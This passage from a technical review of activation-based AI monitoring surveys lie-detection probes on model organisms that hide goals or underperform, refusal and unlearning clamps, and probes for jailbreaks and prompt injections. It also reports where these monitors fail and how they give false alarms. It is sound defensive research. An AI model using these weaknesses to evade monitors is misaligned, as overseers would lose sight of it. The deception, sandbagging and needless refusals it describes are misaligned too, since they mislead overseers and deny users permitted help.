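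In one example, the usual probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. The prompt cast the model as a spokesperson for Boeing, and a customer asked whether the company had known about software faults before the 737 MAX crashes. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may have responded to the model breaking with its role. A probe trained on instructions to tell overt lies correctly did not flag the answer.

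The institute also trained one Apollo probe on its more varied data. The probe's median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. This fits the view that no single probe works for every lie, but the experiment didn't test whether using several would work better.

### What activations add to the text

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) directly measured how much access to activations helps detect lies. They trained small neural networks to detect lies by four Liars' Bench models that had been instructed to deceive. They first gave the networks only the user's question and the reply, then added a summary of the reply's token probabilities, and then added activations one layer at a time, starting near the output.

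Adding activations from one layer raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The networks reached 0.90 when trained on 3,000 transcripts without activations. With activations from one layer, they reached 0.92 from only 100 transcripts and 0.98 from 3,000. Activations therefore helped most when labelled lies were scarce.

The comparison probably understates how useful text is. The text version used compressed word counts, which ignore word order, rather than a fine-tuned language model or a judge. The activations may also have contained traces of the system prompt's instruction to lie, which the text version never received. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their networks may have detected this instruction as well as the lie.

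The benefit did not carry over well to other kinds of lies. With all the data and layers, the average AUROC was 0.99 on familiar lies and 0.67 on new kinds. On the multiple-choice lies told to users who seemed to have harmful aims, detectors that also used activations did slightly worse than those that used only text and token probabilities. Training on more than about 560 transcripts also tended to reduce performance on new kinds of lies.

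In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, obtained much better results on the institute's organisms by training on far more varied data. They collected 163,016 conversations, half of which contained a false statement that contradicted something earlier. Their most complex probe is a small neural network that combines activations from many tokens and six layers.

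The researchers tested the probe on the institute's seven Qwen 3.6 organisms and one of their own. Each organism denied having a hidden goal, sometimes falsely and sometimes truthfully. The researchers removed the written reasoning and added a question about whether the model had responded truthfully. They wrote the answers "Yes" and "No" for the model and compared the probe's scores after each. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two gender organisms, and 0.63 for the maths organism.

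The median of 0.908 is well above the institute's 0.75 for the DYL probe, but the tests differed. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept lies only if a monitor that read the reasoning had flagged them, and honest denials only if the monitor had not flagged them. This selected the clearest cases, though the probe was not given the reasoning. Their results may not hold for models whose reasoning gives no sign of the lie.

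The researchers tested a much simpler signal, the difference between the log-probabilities of an answer admitting the lie and an answer denying it. It did just as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913. An operator who can ask the model another question and read its output probabilities may therefore not need its activations.

Aletheia's Quest, an international competition in 2026, gave a similar result. Al Zami and colleagues report that the winner among the detectors with access to activations used the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript. An ordinary probe would have come fifth among 30 entries on the eight datasets they could test.

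Other experiments by Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that some apparent misses are not lies. The AUROC for the maths organism rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. They argue that, without the example, the model might not believe it underperforms.

The researchers had also trained their own model organism to promote a fictional cloud company, but only to business customers. The probe caught 94% of the model's denials of this goal to business customers, at a false positive rate of 2%, but only 2% of its denials to users of the free service. The researchers suggest that the model behaves like a different character with free users, and that this character may sincerely believe it has no such goal. An auditor who questioned the model only as a free user would probably miss the goal.

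## Clamping features to produce refusals or block information

When a detector flags an exchange, the operator can clamp a feature instead of blocking the exchange, so that the model refuses or cannot produce certain information. Clamping deception features did not stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying in a game. Refusals and hazardous knowledge are easier to test than deception, because anyone reading the output can check whether the model declined a request or answered a biology question correctly.

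### What the operator has to choose

An operator can clamp a feature high to produce a response, such as a refusal, or clamp one low to withhold content, such as virology. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that models represent harm and refusal with separate sets of features and that the harm features trigger the refusal ones. Raising a refusal feature could work against any kind of harm, but it may also make the model decline harmless requests. Suppressing a content feature affects fewer subjects, but the model may give a bad answer instead of declining.

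Operators also have to choose the value at which to clamp a feature, because a weak clamp may have no effect and a strong one may break the model's output. The useful range differs between models, so they have to find it by testing.

The clamp can apply to every token or only to the latest one as the model writes. Clamping only the latest token disturbs less of the computation, but later layers can still use the unchanged activations of earlier tokens, which may contain the information the operator wants to block.

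Finally, the clamp can run all the time, which affects every user, or only after a detection, which makes it depend on the detector.

### A permanent refusal clamp on Phi-3 Mini

In November 2024, O'Brien and colleagues tested a permanent clamp on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that already had safety training. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on activations from one early layer.

To find refusal features, the researchers used a single example. They asked the model to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail and recorded which features were active while it declined. Fifty-two features were active on at least two tokens. The researchers clamped each one to 12 in turn and tested the model on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a collection of safe and unsafe requests, some of which use role play or hypothetical stories. Most features changed the refusal rate for unsafe prompts by less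 than ten percentage points, but feature 22373 raised it from 58% to 97%.

The researchers choose a feature by what happens when they clamp it, so this method does not depend on automatic labels. They chose the feature that produced the most refusals of unsafe prompts, but clamping it also made the model refuse 65% of the safe prompts in the sample. Clamping another feature, 20528, raised refusals of unsafe prompts to 84%, while the model refused only 18% of safe prompts.

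In early trials, the model's answers usually began to change only when the clamp exceeded 10. After testing a range of values on feature 22373, the team chose 10 as a compromise and 12 for uses where safety matters most. The table compares these settings with a written instruction to behave responsibly. XSTest contains unsafe prompts and safe ones with alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process. In the multi-turn attacks, GPT-4o had up to ten turns to lead the model to a harmful answer.

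| | No clamp | Written instruction | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe prompts refused** | | | | |
| WildGuard | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| XSTest | 90.5% | 96.5% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| **Safe prompts refused** | | | | |
| WildGuard | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| XSTest | 21.6% | 55.2% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| **Successful multi-turn attacks** | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
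| **Accuracy** | | | | |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 65.0% | 67.2% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| Arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

On WildGuard, the clamp at 10 raised refusals of unsafe prompts by 32 percentage points and refusals of safe prompts by 35. It made the model more likely to refuse in general without making it better at distinguishing unsafe prompts from safe ones. Many of WildGuard's safe prompts are unusual, so ordinary users would probably see fewer needless refusals than this. The written instruction reduced the success of multi-turn attacks more than either clamp did and hardly affected accuracy, although it caused more needless refusals on XSTest.

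### Why accuracy fell

The loss of accuracy surprised the researchers, since exam questions and arithmetic problems give a model little reason to refuse. The researchers found no refusals among the benchmark answers, but the clamped model got more questions wrong in every group of subjects. On the four-option exam questions, it chose C far more often than any other letter. At a clamp of 12, its accuracy was 36%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

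The SAE's reconstruction error does not explain the drop in accuracy. When the team replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstruction without clamping any features, accuracy was 66.5% on exam questions and 85.7% on arithmetic.

The loss of accuracy does not seem to be specific to refusal features. The team also clamped a feature for philosophy, and accuracy fell by a similar amount or more. With that feature clamped, a request for the email address of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles produced a claim that the "artist and philosopher Alan Turing" had created them. Holding a feature far above its normal level may therefore damage the model whatever the feature represents, though two features in one model are limited evidence.

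The researchers then tried multiplying the refusal feature's existing value instead of setting it to a constant, hoping to change only text in which the feature was already active. A factor of 100 hardly affected accuracy, but it raised needless refusals on XSTest from 22% to 33% without any gain on unsafe prompts. A factor of 500 reduced accuracy on exam questions to 1.8%.

Weaker clamps gave better results against one kind of attack. Some attackers use a program to search for a string of characters that, when added to a request, makes the model begin its answer by agreeing. Against strings optimised for Phi-3 Mini, clamping features 22373 and 20528 together at 4 reduced the success rate from 54% to 13%. Accuracy fell by three points on exam questions and did not fall on the other two benchmarks. The results for this setting don't include refusal rates for safe prompts, so its full side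 effects are unknown.

Clamping feature 22373 at 4 did little against an attack in which a language model rewords the request after each failure. The attack succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 91% without a clamp. Reducing this to 10% required a clamp of 12, and at that level the model loses much of its general ability.

Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern at lower values. The table gives the results for the better of two refusal features.

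| Clamp value | Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | Safe WildGuard prompts refused | Exam accuracy | Arithmetic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 3.1% | 68.0% | 78.9% |
| 1.5 | 72.8% | 6.9% | 65.6% | 81.4% |
| 2.5 | 80.0% | 11.9% | 59.1% | 60.7% |
| 3 | 82.2% | 16.2% | 53.1% | 7.1% |

Going from 2.5 to 3 gained two percentage points in refusals of unsafe prompts and almost destroyed the model's arithmetic. An operator who tuned the clamp on refusals alone could easily pass this point without noticing. (A summary table in the paper also gives 60.65% for needless refusals on XSTest at 2.5. This appears to be the arithmetic score copied into the wrong column, because the detailed results give 8%, the same as without a clamp.)

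### Refusal features in newer models

Alibaba researchers confirmed that a feature found from a single refusal can make newer models refuse more. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the same search to two small Qwen3 models, using a refused request for help with hacking. They added the feature's direction to the activations instead of clamping the feature.

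On XSTest, Qwen3-4B's refusals of unsafe prompts rose from 69% to 95%, but its refusals of safe prompts rose from 3% to 52%. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, refusals rose from 60% to 76% on unsafe prompts and from 4% to 10% on safe ones. Adding a random feature's direction instead did not increase refusals. He and colleagues wanted the models to refuse everything, so they did not try to limit needless refusals. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry". They reported no scores for general ability in this case study.

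Other recent work suggests why the side effects could be so wide. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) tested directions that make models refuse when added to their activations, and randomly removed numbers from these directions. They kept most of their effect until about 40% of the numbers were gone, which suggests that the refusal signal is spread redundantly across the activation. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) likewise attributes the effect to about half of the activation's dimensions. A clamp that changed only those dimensions might do less damage, but the damage may not come from the other half, so this would need testing on general benchmarks.

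### Clamping only the prompts that a classifier flags

O'Brien and colleagues reduced most of the side effects by adding a text classifier, a fine-tuned language model with seven billion parameters. They applied the clamp at 12 to Phi-3 Mini only when the classifier labeled the prompt unsafe.

| | No clamp | Permanent clamp | Clamp on flagged prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3% | 96.0% | 85.9% |
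| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0% | 68.4% | 9.1% |
| Exam accuracy | 68.8% | 36.0% | 66.2% |
| Arithmetic accuracy | 82.5% | 35.6% | 84.7% |

The conditional clamp kept almost three quarters of the gain in refusals and avoided most of the damage. The small rise in arithmetic accuracy is probably noise, since the clamp rarely runs on arithmetic. But the classifier came from the creators of WildGuard, so it may do worse on prompts from other sources. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that jailbreaks can evade such classifiers, in which case the clamp is not applied. They did not repeat the multi-turn attacks with the conditional clamp.

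A conditional intervention still needs a strength. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) describes a way to calculate it from data, intended for languages in which models refuse harmful requests less reliably. A classifier checks each prompt's activation, and if its score exceeds a threshold, the method adds a multiple λ of a direction for harmfulness:

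λ = Q₇₅(harmful prompts) − Q₂₅(harmless prompts)

Q₇₅ and Q₂₅ are the 75th and 25th percentiles of the prompts' scores along that direction, measured in a language with plentiful training data. If they are 9 and 1, the method adds 8 units. This keeps the change close to the normal difference between harmless and harmful prompts, whereas a fixed clamp may far exceed it.

### Blocking hazardous biology

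The trigger can also come from the SAE itself, so no separate classifier is needed. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) tried this with Gemma 2 2B in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*. They wanted the model to fail multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology but still answer ordinary questions correctly.

They chose the trigger features by comparing two collections of biology texts, one hazardous and one harmless. They discarded any feature that was active too often in the harmless texts, for example on more than one token in 10,000. From the rest, they kept the ones that were active most often in the hazardous texts. They then tested two rules:

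- **Clamp Prime.** When a trigger feature becomes active, the rule sets that same feature to a large negative value. The best version used five features and a value of −300.
- **Refusal Clamp.** When any trigger feature exceeds a threshold, the rule leaves the trigger alone and clamps one other feature, which an automatic label connects with refusal. The best version used ten triggers, a threshold of 0.05 and a value of −500.

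The name "Refusal Clamp" is misleading, because the rule does not produce a polite refusal. This version of Gemma was not trained as a chat assistant, and the clamp pushes the feature far below zero, so the model's output likely breaks down. In one test, the clamped model wrote gibberish.

The next table shows how the rules apply to three prompts, with only three triggers to keep the example short. The activation values are invented, and each is the feature's highest value in the prompt.

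| Trigger feature | Harmless: which river runs through Cairo? | Hazardous: how could someone make a virus more dangerous? | Harmless: how long should I stay at home with Covid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral RNA | 0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Viral infections | 0.02 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Disease statistics | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Does any value exceed 0.05? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Model runs normally | Clamp runs | Clamp runs by mistake |

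For the hazardous prompt, Clamp Prime changes the first two features from 6.0 and 3.5 to −300. Refusal Clamp leaves them unchanged and sets the refusal feature to −500. In the Cairo question, the value of 0.02 is below the threshold, so no feature is clamped. If the rule ran whenever a feature was above zero, it would disrupt the answer.

The size of the clamp does not depend on the strength of the evidence. A trigger at 0.06 causes the same change as one at 6.0, so a marginal false detection does as much damage as a clear one.

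Khoriaty and colleagues say Clamp Prime improves on a 2024 method by Farrell, Lau and Conmy by slightly raising the threshold. However, the published settings for their best version list an ordinary clamp with a threshold of zero, so it is unclear how much the raised threshold contributed to that version's result.

### Accuracy on hazardous and ordinary questions

The researchers used 1,273 questions about hazardous biology and 725 exam questions on history, geography, human ageing and computer science. Guessing would score 25%. They compared their rules with RMU, a method that retrains the model so that its activations on hazardous text become random.

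| | Hazardous biology | Ordinary questions | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 58.6% | 57.1% | 0 |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% | 0.81 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% | 0.80 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% | 0.82 |

The combined score starts from the share of above-chance accuracy that a model retains:

R = (new accuracy − 0.25) / (old accuracy − 0.25), with a maximum of 1

The score is then R(ordinary) × (1 − R(hazardous)). Refusal Clamp retained 0.88 on ordinary questions and 0.065 on hazardous ones, which gives 0.88 × 0.935 = 0.82. RMU scored almost as high without any loss on ordinary questions. The difference between their scores is too small to be reliable with this many questions. An operator who cared more about ordinary users would prefer RMU.

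If the model can only guess whenever the clamp runs, these figures imply that Refusal Clamp ran on about 94% of the hazardous questions and 12% of the ordinary ones. These estimates would be too low if the model kept some of its accuracy on clamped questions. A false positive rate of 12% would be very high for a monitor on real traffic.

Rare false detections add up over a whole text, as they do with maximum pooling in the Gemini probes. If each of ten triggers is active on one harmless token in 10,000, and no two are active on the same token, a harmless text of 100 tokens has about a 10% chance of setting off the clamp.

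Clamping would probably interfere most with questions close to the blocked subject. The labels of the ten triggers include mentions of the coronavirus pandemic, respiratory conditions and their treatment, mental health during the pandemic, and safety rules for public spaces. None of these is specific to weapons. Apart from human ageing, the ordinary questions in the test had little to do with medicine, so the test provides almost no evidence of how much clamping would hinder a patient or a medical student.

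The researchers also searched for a string of characters that would make the models answer a question when added to it. Both the clamped model and the RMU model kept producing gibberish. Khoriaty and colleagues acknowledge that the attack, which they tried on only one question, was probably too weak, because others had already broken retraining methods by using more computation. They also note that anyone with the model's weights can easily remove a clamp, so clamping can protect only models that the provider runs itself.

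### Suppressing memorised email addresses

At Rakuten, the detector removes personal data from customers' messages. A model can also reveal personal data that it memorised in training, and Frikha and colleagues at Huawei tried to prevent this by changing features. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on emails from the energy company Enron and gave it 13,200 prompts that each named a person and left that person's address to be completed. The model gave the correct address for about 680 of the prompts (5.15%).

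To find the features to suppress, the researchers ran 1,538 email passages through the model and ranked the SAE's features by their total activation on the addresses. At each generation step, they set the top features to zero at the latest token, which amounts to a permanent clamp. They also tried subtracting a direction associated with email addresses, changing only features that were already active.

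The table compares these changes with the same methods applied directly to the activation's values. Accuracy is the average over three sets of general and scientific questions.

| Change | Leaks, SAE features | Accuracy, SAE features | Leaks, raw activation | Accuracy, raw activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.15% | 58.52% | 5.15% | 58.77% |
| Top 1,000 set to zero | 0.03% | 58.25% | 2.83% | 58.07% |
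| Top 2,000 set to zero | 0.01% | 58.05% | 0.01% | 55.40% |
| Probe direction, top features only, strength 300 | 0% | 58.19% | 0.03% | 58.07% |
| Difference between averages, strength 300 | 0% | 53.83% | 0% | 56.71% |

Setting 1,000 features to zero stopped nearly all the leaks and lowered accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point, a much better tradeoff than clamping features to produce refusals in Phi-3 Mini. Changing features only at the latest token probably helps, as does setting features to zero instead of forcing one far above its normal level.

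The evidence that SAE features are better than the raw activation is weaker than it looks. An activation in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers, so setting 2,000 of them to zero erases 87% of it, while setting 2,000 of the 65,536 SAE features to zero affects only about 3% of them. SAE features and the raw activation performed almost equally well with a probe direction, and the raw activation kept more accuracy with the difference between averages. Frikha and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the SAE consistently improves the trade-off.

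The accuracy tests may also be too easy to pass. Erasing 87% of the latest token's activation lowered accuracy by only about three percentage points, which suggests that the tests are not very sensitive to changes at that token. The tests also do not show whether the model can still write an address it should give, such as a shop's public contact address. The leak count covers only the correct address of the person named in the prompt, so it would not include another person's address.

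The method needed few examples. Zeroing features chosen from 1% of the email passages still reduced leaks to 0.05%. A probe direction learned from 1% of its data left leaks at 2.52%, compared with none when learned from all the data.

### A clamp or a fixed refusal

Once a detector has flagged a prompt, the simplest response is to return a fixed refusal. O'Brien and colleagues compared their conditional clamp with no clamp and with a permanent one, but not with a fixed refusal. We can estimate that comparison from their figures if the prompts that the classifier flagged were otherwise typical.

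The permanent clamp added 37.7 percentage points on unsafe prompts and the conditional clamp added 27.6, so the classifier must have flagged about 73% of those prompts. The same calculation for safe prompts gives about 5%. A fixed refusal would turn away every flagged prompt, and the model would handle the rest as usual.

| Response to a flagged prompt | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
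|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| Clamp at 12 | 85.9% | 9.1% |
| Fixed refusal (estimate) | About 89% | About 11% |

The fixed refusal stops slightly more unsafe prompts than the clamp does. The clamp lets through about a third of the safe prompts that were wrongly flagged, but the answers then come from a model that solves only 36% of arithmetic problems. Users may not notice when one of these answers is wrong, whereas users who receive a refusal can see what happened and rephrase the question.

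For email addresses, the natural alternative to clamping is to filter the model's output with a text pattern, like the one that labelled the training data for Frikha and colleagues' probe. This would remove addresses without changing the model's computation. Frikha and colleagues did not compare clamping with such a filter. A clamp might prevent the model from recalling addresses in unusual formats, which a pattern would miss, but this would need testing.

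A clamp has a clearer advantage when no detector reliably catches the attack. The weak permanent clamp on Phi-3 Mini stopped most attacks that used optimised strings, without needing to recognise them. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest clamping when a classifier is unsure about a prompt, since refusing outright would turn away too many harmless users. A mild clamp might work here, but they tested the conditional clamp only at a value of 12, where the answers were least reliable.

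Side effects also matter less in a model with a narrow job. Losing knowledge of virology would harm the users of a medical assistant but not the customers of a shop's assistant. The operator would have to measure how much performance drops on the assistant's own tasks, including harmless questions close to the blocked subject, because a general test can miss that damage.

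## Malicious prompts and agent runs unlike the training data

A clamp or refusal that depends on a detector protects only against attacks that the detector recognises. Many attacks will differ from the detector's training examples, which can make it perform much worse. The UK institute's probes, for example, did much worse on lies that models had learned in training than on lies they were instructed to tell. Agents are models that carry out tasks by calling tools over many steps, and each step adds another chance of a false alarm.

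### Testing on a dataset left out of training

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how well a probe recognises malicious prompts from a source it has never seen. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. They cover four main kinds of attack:

- harmful requests, which ask for forbidden content
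- jailbreaks
- prompt injections, which try to replace a model's instructions, sometimes indirectly through an email or tool result that an agent reads
- extraction attempts, which try to make a model reveal something secret, such as a password in its instructions

The probe is linear and uses the activation of Llama 3.1 8B's final layer at the last token of the user's message.

An ordinary test sets aside a random part of the data, so prompts from the same datasets appear in both training and testing. Suppose the harmless examples are all office emails and the malicious ones all come from a password-guessing game. A probe could separate them by checking for a subject line. It would score 100% on new prompts from the same two sources, but it would classify a malicious instruction hidden in an email as harmless.

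Public datasets make this kind of mistake likely. Fomin had 17 datasets after merging two similar ones, and 11 of them contained only malicious or only harmless prompts. In those 11, anything that reveals the source also reveals the label.

Fomin therefore trained the probe on all the datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The table compares the resulting AUROC with the AUROC from cross-validation, which splits the data randomly into five parts and tests on each in turn.

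| Model | Cross-validation | Left-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

On Llama, the chance that a harmless prompt scores higher than a malicious one rises from 0.4% to 8.8% when the prompts come from datasets left out of training. Differences in scale may account for part of this increase, because the 8.8% figure ranks together scores from 17 separately trained probes. For the other three models, Fomin chose the layer that did best on the left-out datasets, so their results are slightly optimistic.

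The drop varies widely between datasets and models. On Llama, accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.7% on one dataset and from 94.5% to 69.1% on another. In InjecAgent, a set of attacks that plant instructions in tool results, the probe caught 98.9% of the attacks on Llama 3.1 8B but none on the smallest Qwen.

Leaving one dataset out of training can still overstate a detector's performance on new data if a similar dataset remains. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests. The probe caught 71.1% of their prompts when Fomin left out one dataset at a time, but only 44.6% when both were left out.

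Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found a much larger drop when they trained each probe on only one malicious dataset. They also used the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, but their classifier and harmless examples were different, so the comparison is rough.

| Malicious training data | AdvBench prompts caught | HarmBench prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions only | 15.2% | 7.5% |
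| BeaverTailsEval only | 41.7% | 29.0% |
| All of Fomin's datasets except the one tested | 90.8% | 42.8% |

The probes trained on a single malicious dataset were more than 99% accurate on data similar to their training data. More varied training data probably explains much of Fomin's better result, but even that probe missed most HarmBench prompts.

### Signs of the dataset instead of the attack

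Fomin used SAE features to check whether the probe relied on signs of the dataset. For each feature j, the check compares its weight in a probe trained on everything, wⱼ, with its weight when dataset i is missing:

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ without dataset i / wⱼ)

If a feature's weight falls from 2.0 to 0.3 when one dataset is left out, the ratio r is 0.15, and most of the feature's weight comes from that dataset. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if r is below 0.5. By this standard, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama and 22 of the 50 on Gemma were shortcuts. A separate classifier correctly identified a prompt's dataset from Llama's SAE features 96.6% of the time.

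However, removing the 14 shortcuts hardly changed the results on left-out data. The average AUROC on datasets with both kinds of prompt went from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the drop.

In another experiment, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the raw activations that best identified the datasets. This lowered accuracy on left-out data by 1.75 percentage points, while removing random directions made almost no difference. After the removal, the probe caught 21 points more of one set of email attacks but 34 points fewer of InjecAgent's. These directions therefore seem to carry information about attacks too, which makes them hard to remove without hurting detection. None of the seven remedies Fomin tried raised accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

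Wang and colleagues tested the role of wording more directly. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request but keep the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes on three models still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes flagged at most 17%. Simple classifiers that counted words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on ordinary test splits.

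Better training data can avoid at least some of these false cues. For example, Smith and colleagues' harmful-intent probe stayed almost perfect on unfamiliar prompts.

A probe can also learn to detect the way researchers inserted an attack. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, pasted banners with malicious instructions into screenshots from recorded web tasks. A probe on the model that read the screenshots separated the altered steps from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998. The researchers then replaced the instructions with gibberish and kept the banner's position, size, font and colour. The same probe distinguished malicious banners from gibberish ones with an AUROC of about 0.49, no better than chance.

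Li and colleagues trained a classifier to detect instructions planted in text using four numbers, including how much longer the prompt was than its clean version. Its AUROC was 1.0, while the probes scored 0.71 and 0.77. The test included only 20 web tasks, so the probe for banners may still respond somewhat to their meaning, but its score of 0.998 is not evidence that it does.

### Text filters at equal false positive rates

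Fomin also compared the probe with three text filters, testing the probe on datasets left out of its training. Llama Guard is a fine-tuned safety classifier with eight billion parameters. Prompt Guard 2 is a much smaller fine-tuned classifier for jailbreaks and injections. The third filter is Llama 3.1 8B itself, prompted to act as a judge.

At its default threshold, the probe caught 69.7% of harmful requests, while Llama Guard caught 97.4%. The probe did better on jailbreaks (71.2% against 28.9%) and indirect injections (66.7% against 27.4%), but it also flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 3.0% for Llama Guard. The 6.8% is an average over very different datasets. The probe flagged 17.4% of ordinary office emails and 0.4% of the prompts in a set of general instructions.

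For a fairer comparison, Fomin adjusted the probe's threshold to match each filter's false positive rate. The table shows the share of attacks caught.

| Attack | Prompt Guard 2 (0.4%) | Probe (0.4%) | Llama Guard (3.0%) | Probe (3.0%) | Judge (4.4%) | Probe (4.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 45.8% | 97.4% | 63.9% | 85.8% | 67.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 55.6% | 60.0% | 62.7% |
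| Indirect injections | 37.3% | 20.5% | 27.4% | 60.4% | 7.1% | 64.9% |
| Injections in tool results | – | 24.3% | – | 87.9% | 21.5% | 94.5% |
| Extraction attempts | 100% | 11.5% | 15.2% | 54.1% | 31.8% | 63.4% |

Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard have no result for tool results because their input formats cannot represent the tools' definitions.

At the two higher false positive rates, the probe is clearly better on injections. At 0.4%, Prompt Guard 2 does better on everything except harmful requests. The comparison with Prompt Guard 2 contradicts Fomin's claim, in the summary, that the probe leads all three filters on indirect injections at equal false positive rates. The 0.4% rate is also closer to what an operator with many harmless users would need.

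The judge's results depend heavily on its instruction. In a test of four instructions, it caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, with false positive rates from 0.5% to 18.9%. Adding three examples to the instruction raised its recall to 46.0% at a false positive rate of 3.5%. The probe's recall was 68.2% at about the same false positive rate, a much smaller lead than in the table.

The three filters also had different training data from the probe. Fomin tested two other ready-made text classifiers based on DeBERTa, but did not train a text classifier on the same prompts as the probe. The comparison therefore helps an operator choose among existing tools but does not show whether activations generalise better than text.

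### Alarms over an agent's run

A monitor that ranks individual attempts well may still be useless as an alarm. Suppose an agent makes 100 harmless attempts at its tasks, and the monitor gives 92 of them a score of 1 and the other eight a score of 3. Harmful attempts always score 2. A harmful attempt outranks 92% of the harmless ones, so the AUROC is 0.92. But any threshold low enough to flag harmful attempts also flags 8% of the harmless ones. If the operator accepts false alarms on at most 5% of harmless attempts, the threshold must be above 3, and the monitor misses every harmful attempt.

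Lowering the threshold to 1.5 would catch every harmful attempt but also flag the eight harmless ones. One task in ten has a false alarm if those eight all belong to the same task, and eight in ten do if each belongs to a different task. The AUROC and the false positive rate per attempt are the same in both cases, but reviewers who investigate each affected task would have far more work in the second.

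Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the formula for the case where false alarms occur independently. If each harmless step or attempt has a false positive rate p, the chance of at least one false alarm in n of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a task is 22.6% with five checks, 40.1% with ten and 64.2% with twenty. False alarms may cluster, though, so the operator has to measure the rate for whole tasks.

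Gao did this with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent reads tool results that contain planted instructions. The agent, Qwen 2.5 7B, attempted each task ten times. Just after the agent read the planted instruction in each attempt, the monitor scored the attempt to predict whether the agent would carry the instruction out.

This test scores the ten attempts at each task together. A task counts as a false alarm if any safe attempt raises an alarm and as a catch if any unsafe attempt does, so a task with both kinds of attempt can count as both. This scoring represents a system that may retry a task, but not one that runs it once or stops at the first alarm.

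Gao set the thresholds on separate tasks, aiming for false alarms on at most 5% or 10% of units. The text monitor combined word patterns, information about the tools and predictions from a larger Qwen model given the same history.

| Monitor | False alarms, 5% target | Catches, 5% target | False alarms, 10% target | Catches, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 2 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 15 of 75 | 22 of 38 |
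| Activation at the last token | 0 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 14 of 75 | 20 of 38 |
| Text and last activation | 0 of 75 | 1 of 38 | 15 of 75 | 22 of 38 |
| Average activation | 0 of 75 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 4 of 38 |

The average-activation monitor had the highest AUROC for single attempts, 0.92, but it caught nothing at the 5% false-alarm target. The thresholds also did not transfer reliably to new user tasks, even though the agent and the type of attack stayed the same. At the 10% target, the first three monitors raised false alarms on 18.7% to 20.0% of the units. If the new tasks came from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold, the last-token monitor would have about a 0.2% chance of raising so many false alarms.

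Sometimes an operator has too little data to set a threshold. If the threshold is the highest score among m independent harmless units, the chance that the true false positive rate exceeds a target α is at most (1 − α)ᵐ. Keeping this chance below 5% takes at least 59 units for a 5% target and 29 for a 10% target. In Gao's test of an agent using business software in a browser, a probe predicted task failure with an AUROC of 0.87, but only 23 independent harmless units were available, too few even for the 10% target. More steps from the same tasks would not have added independent units.

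Activations were more useful for single requests. On a set of high-stakes messages, adding them to a simple word-based monitor raised recall from 38% to 64% at the 5% target. On requests that a model might refuse, recall rose from 61% to 72%. The agent results are less certain because they come from one small model, and AgentDojo had only 38 unsafe tasks, below the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance. They also depend on which attempts are counted. When Gao counted only the first attempt at each task, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 unsafe tasks at the 5% target and the combined monitor caught 2, with no false alarms from either.

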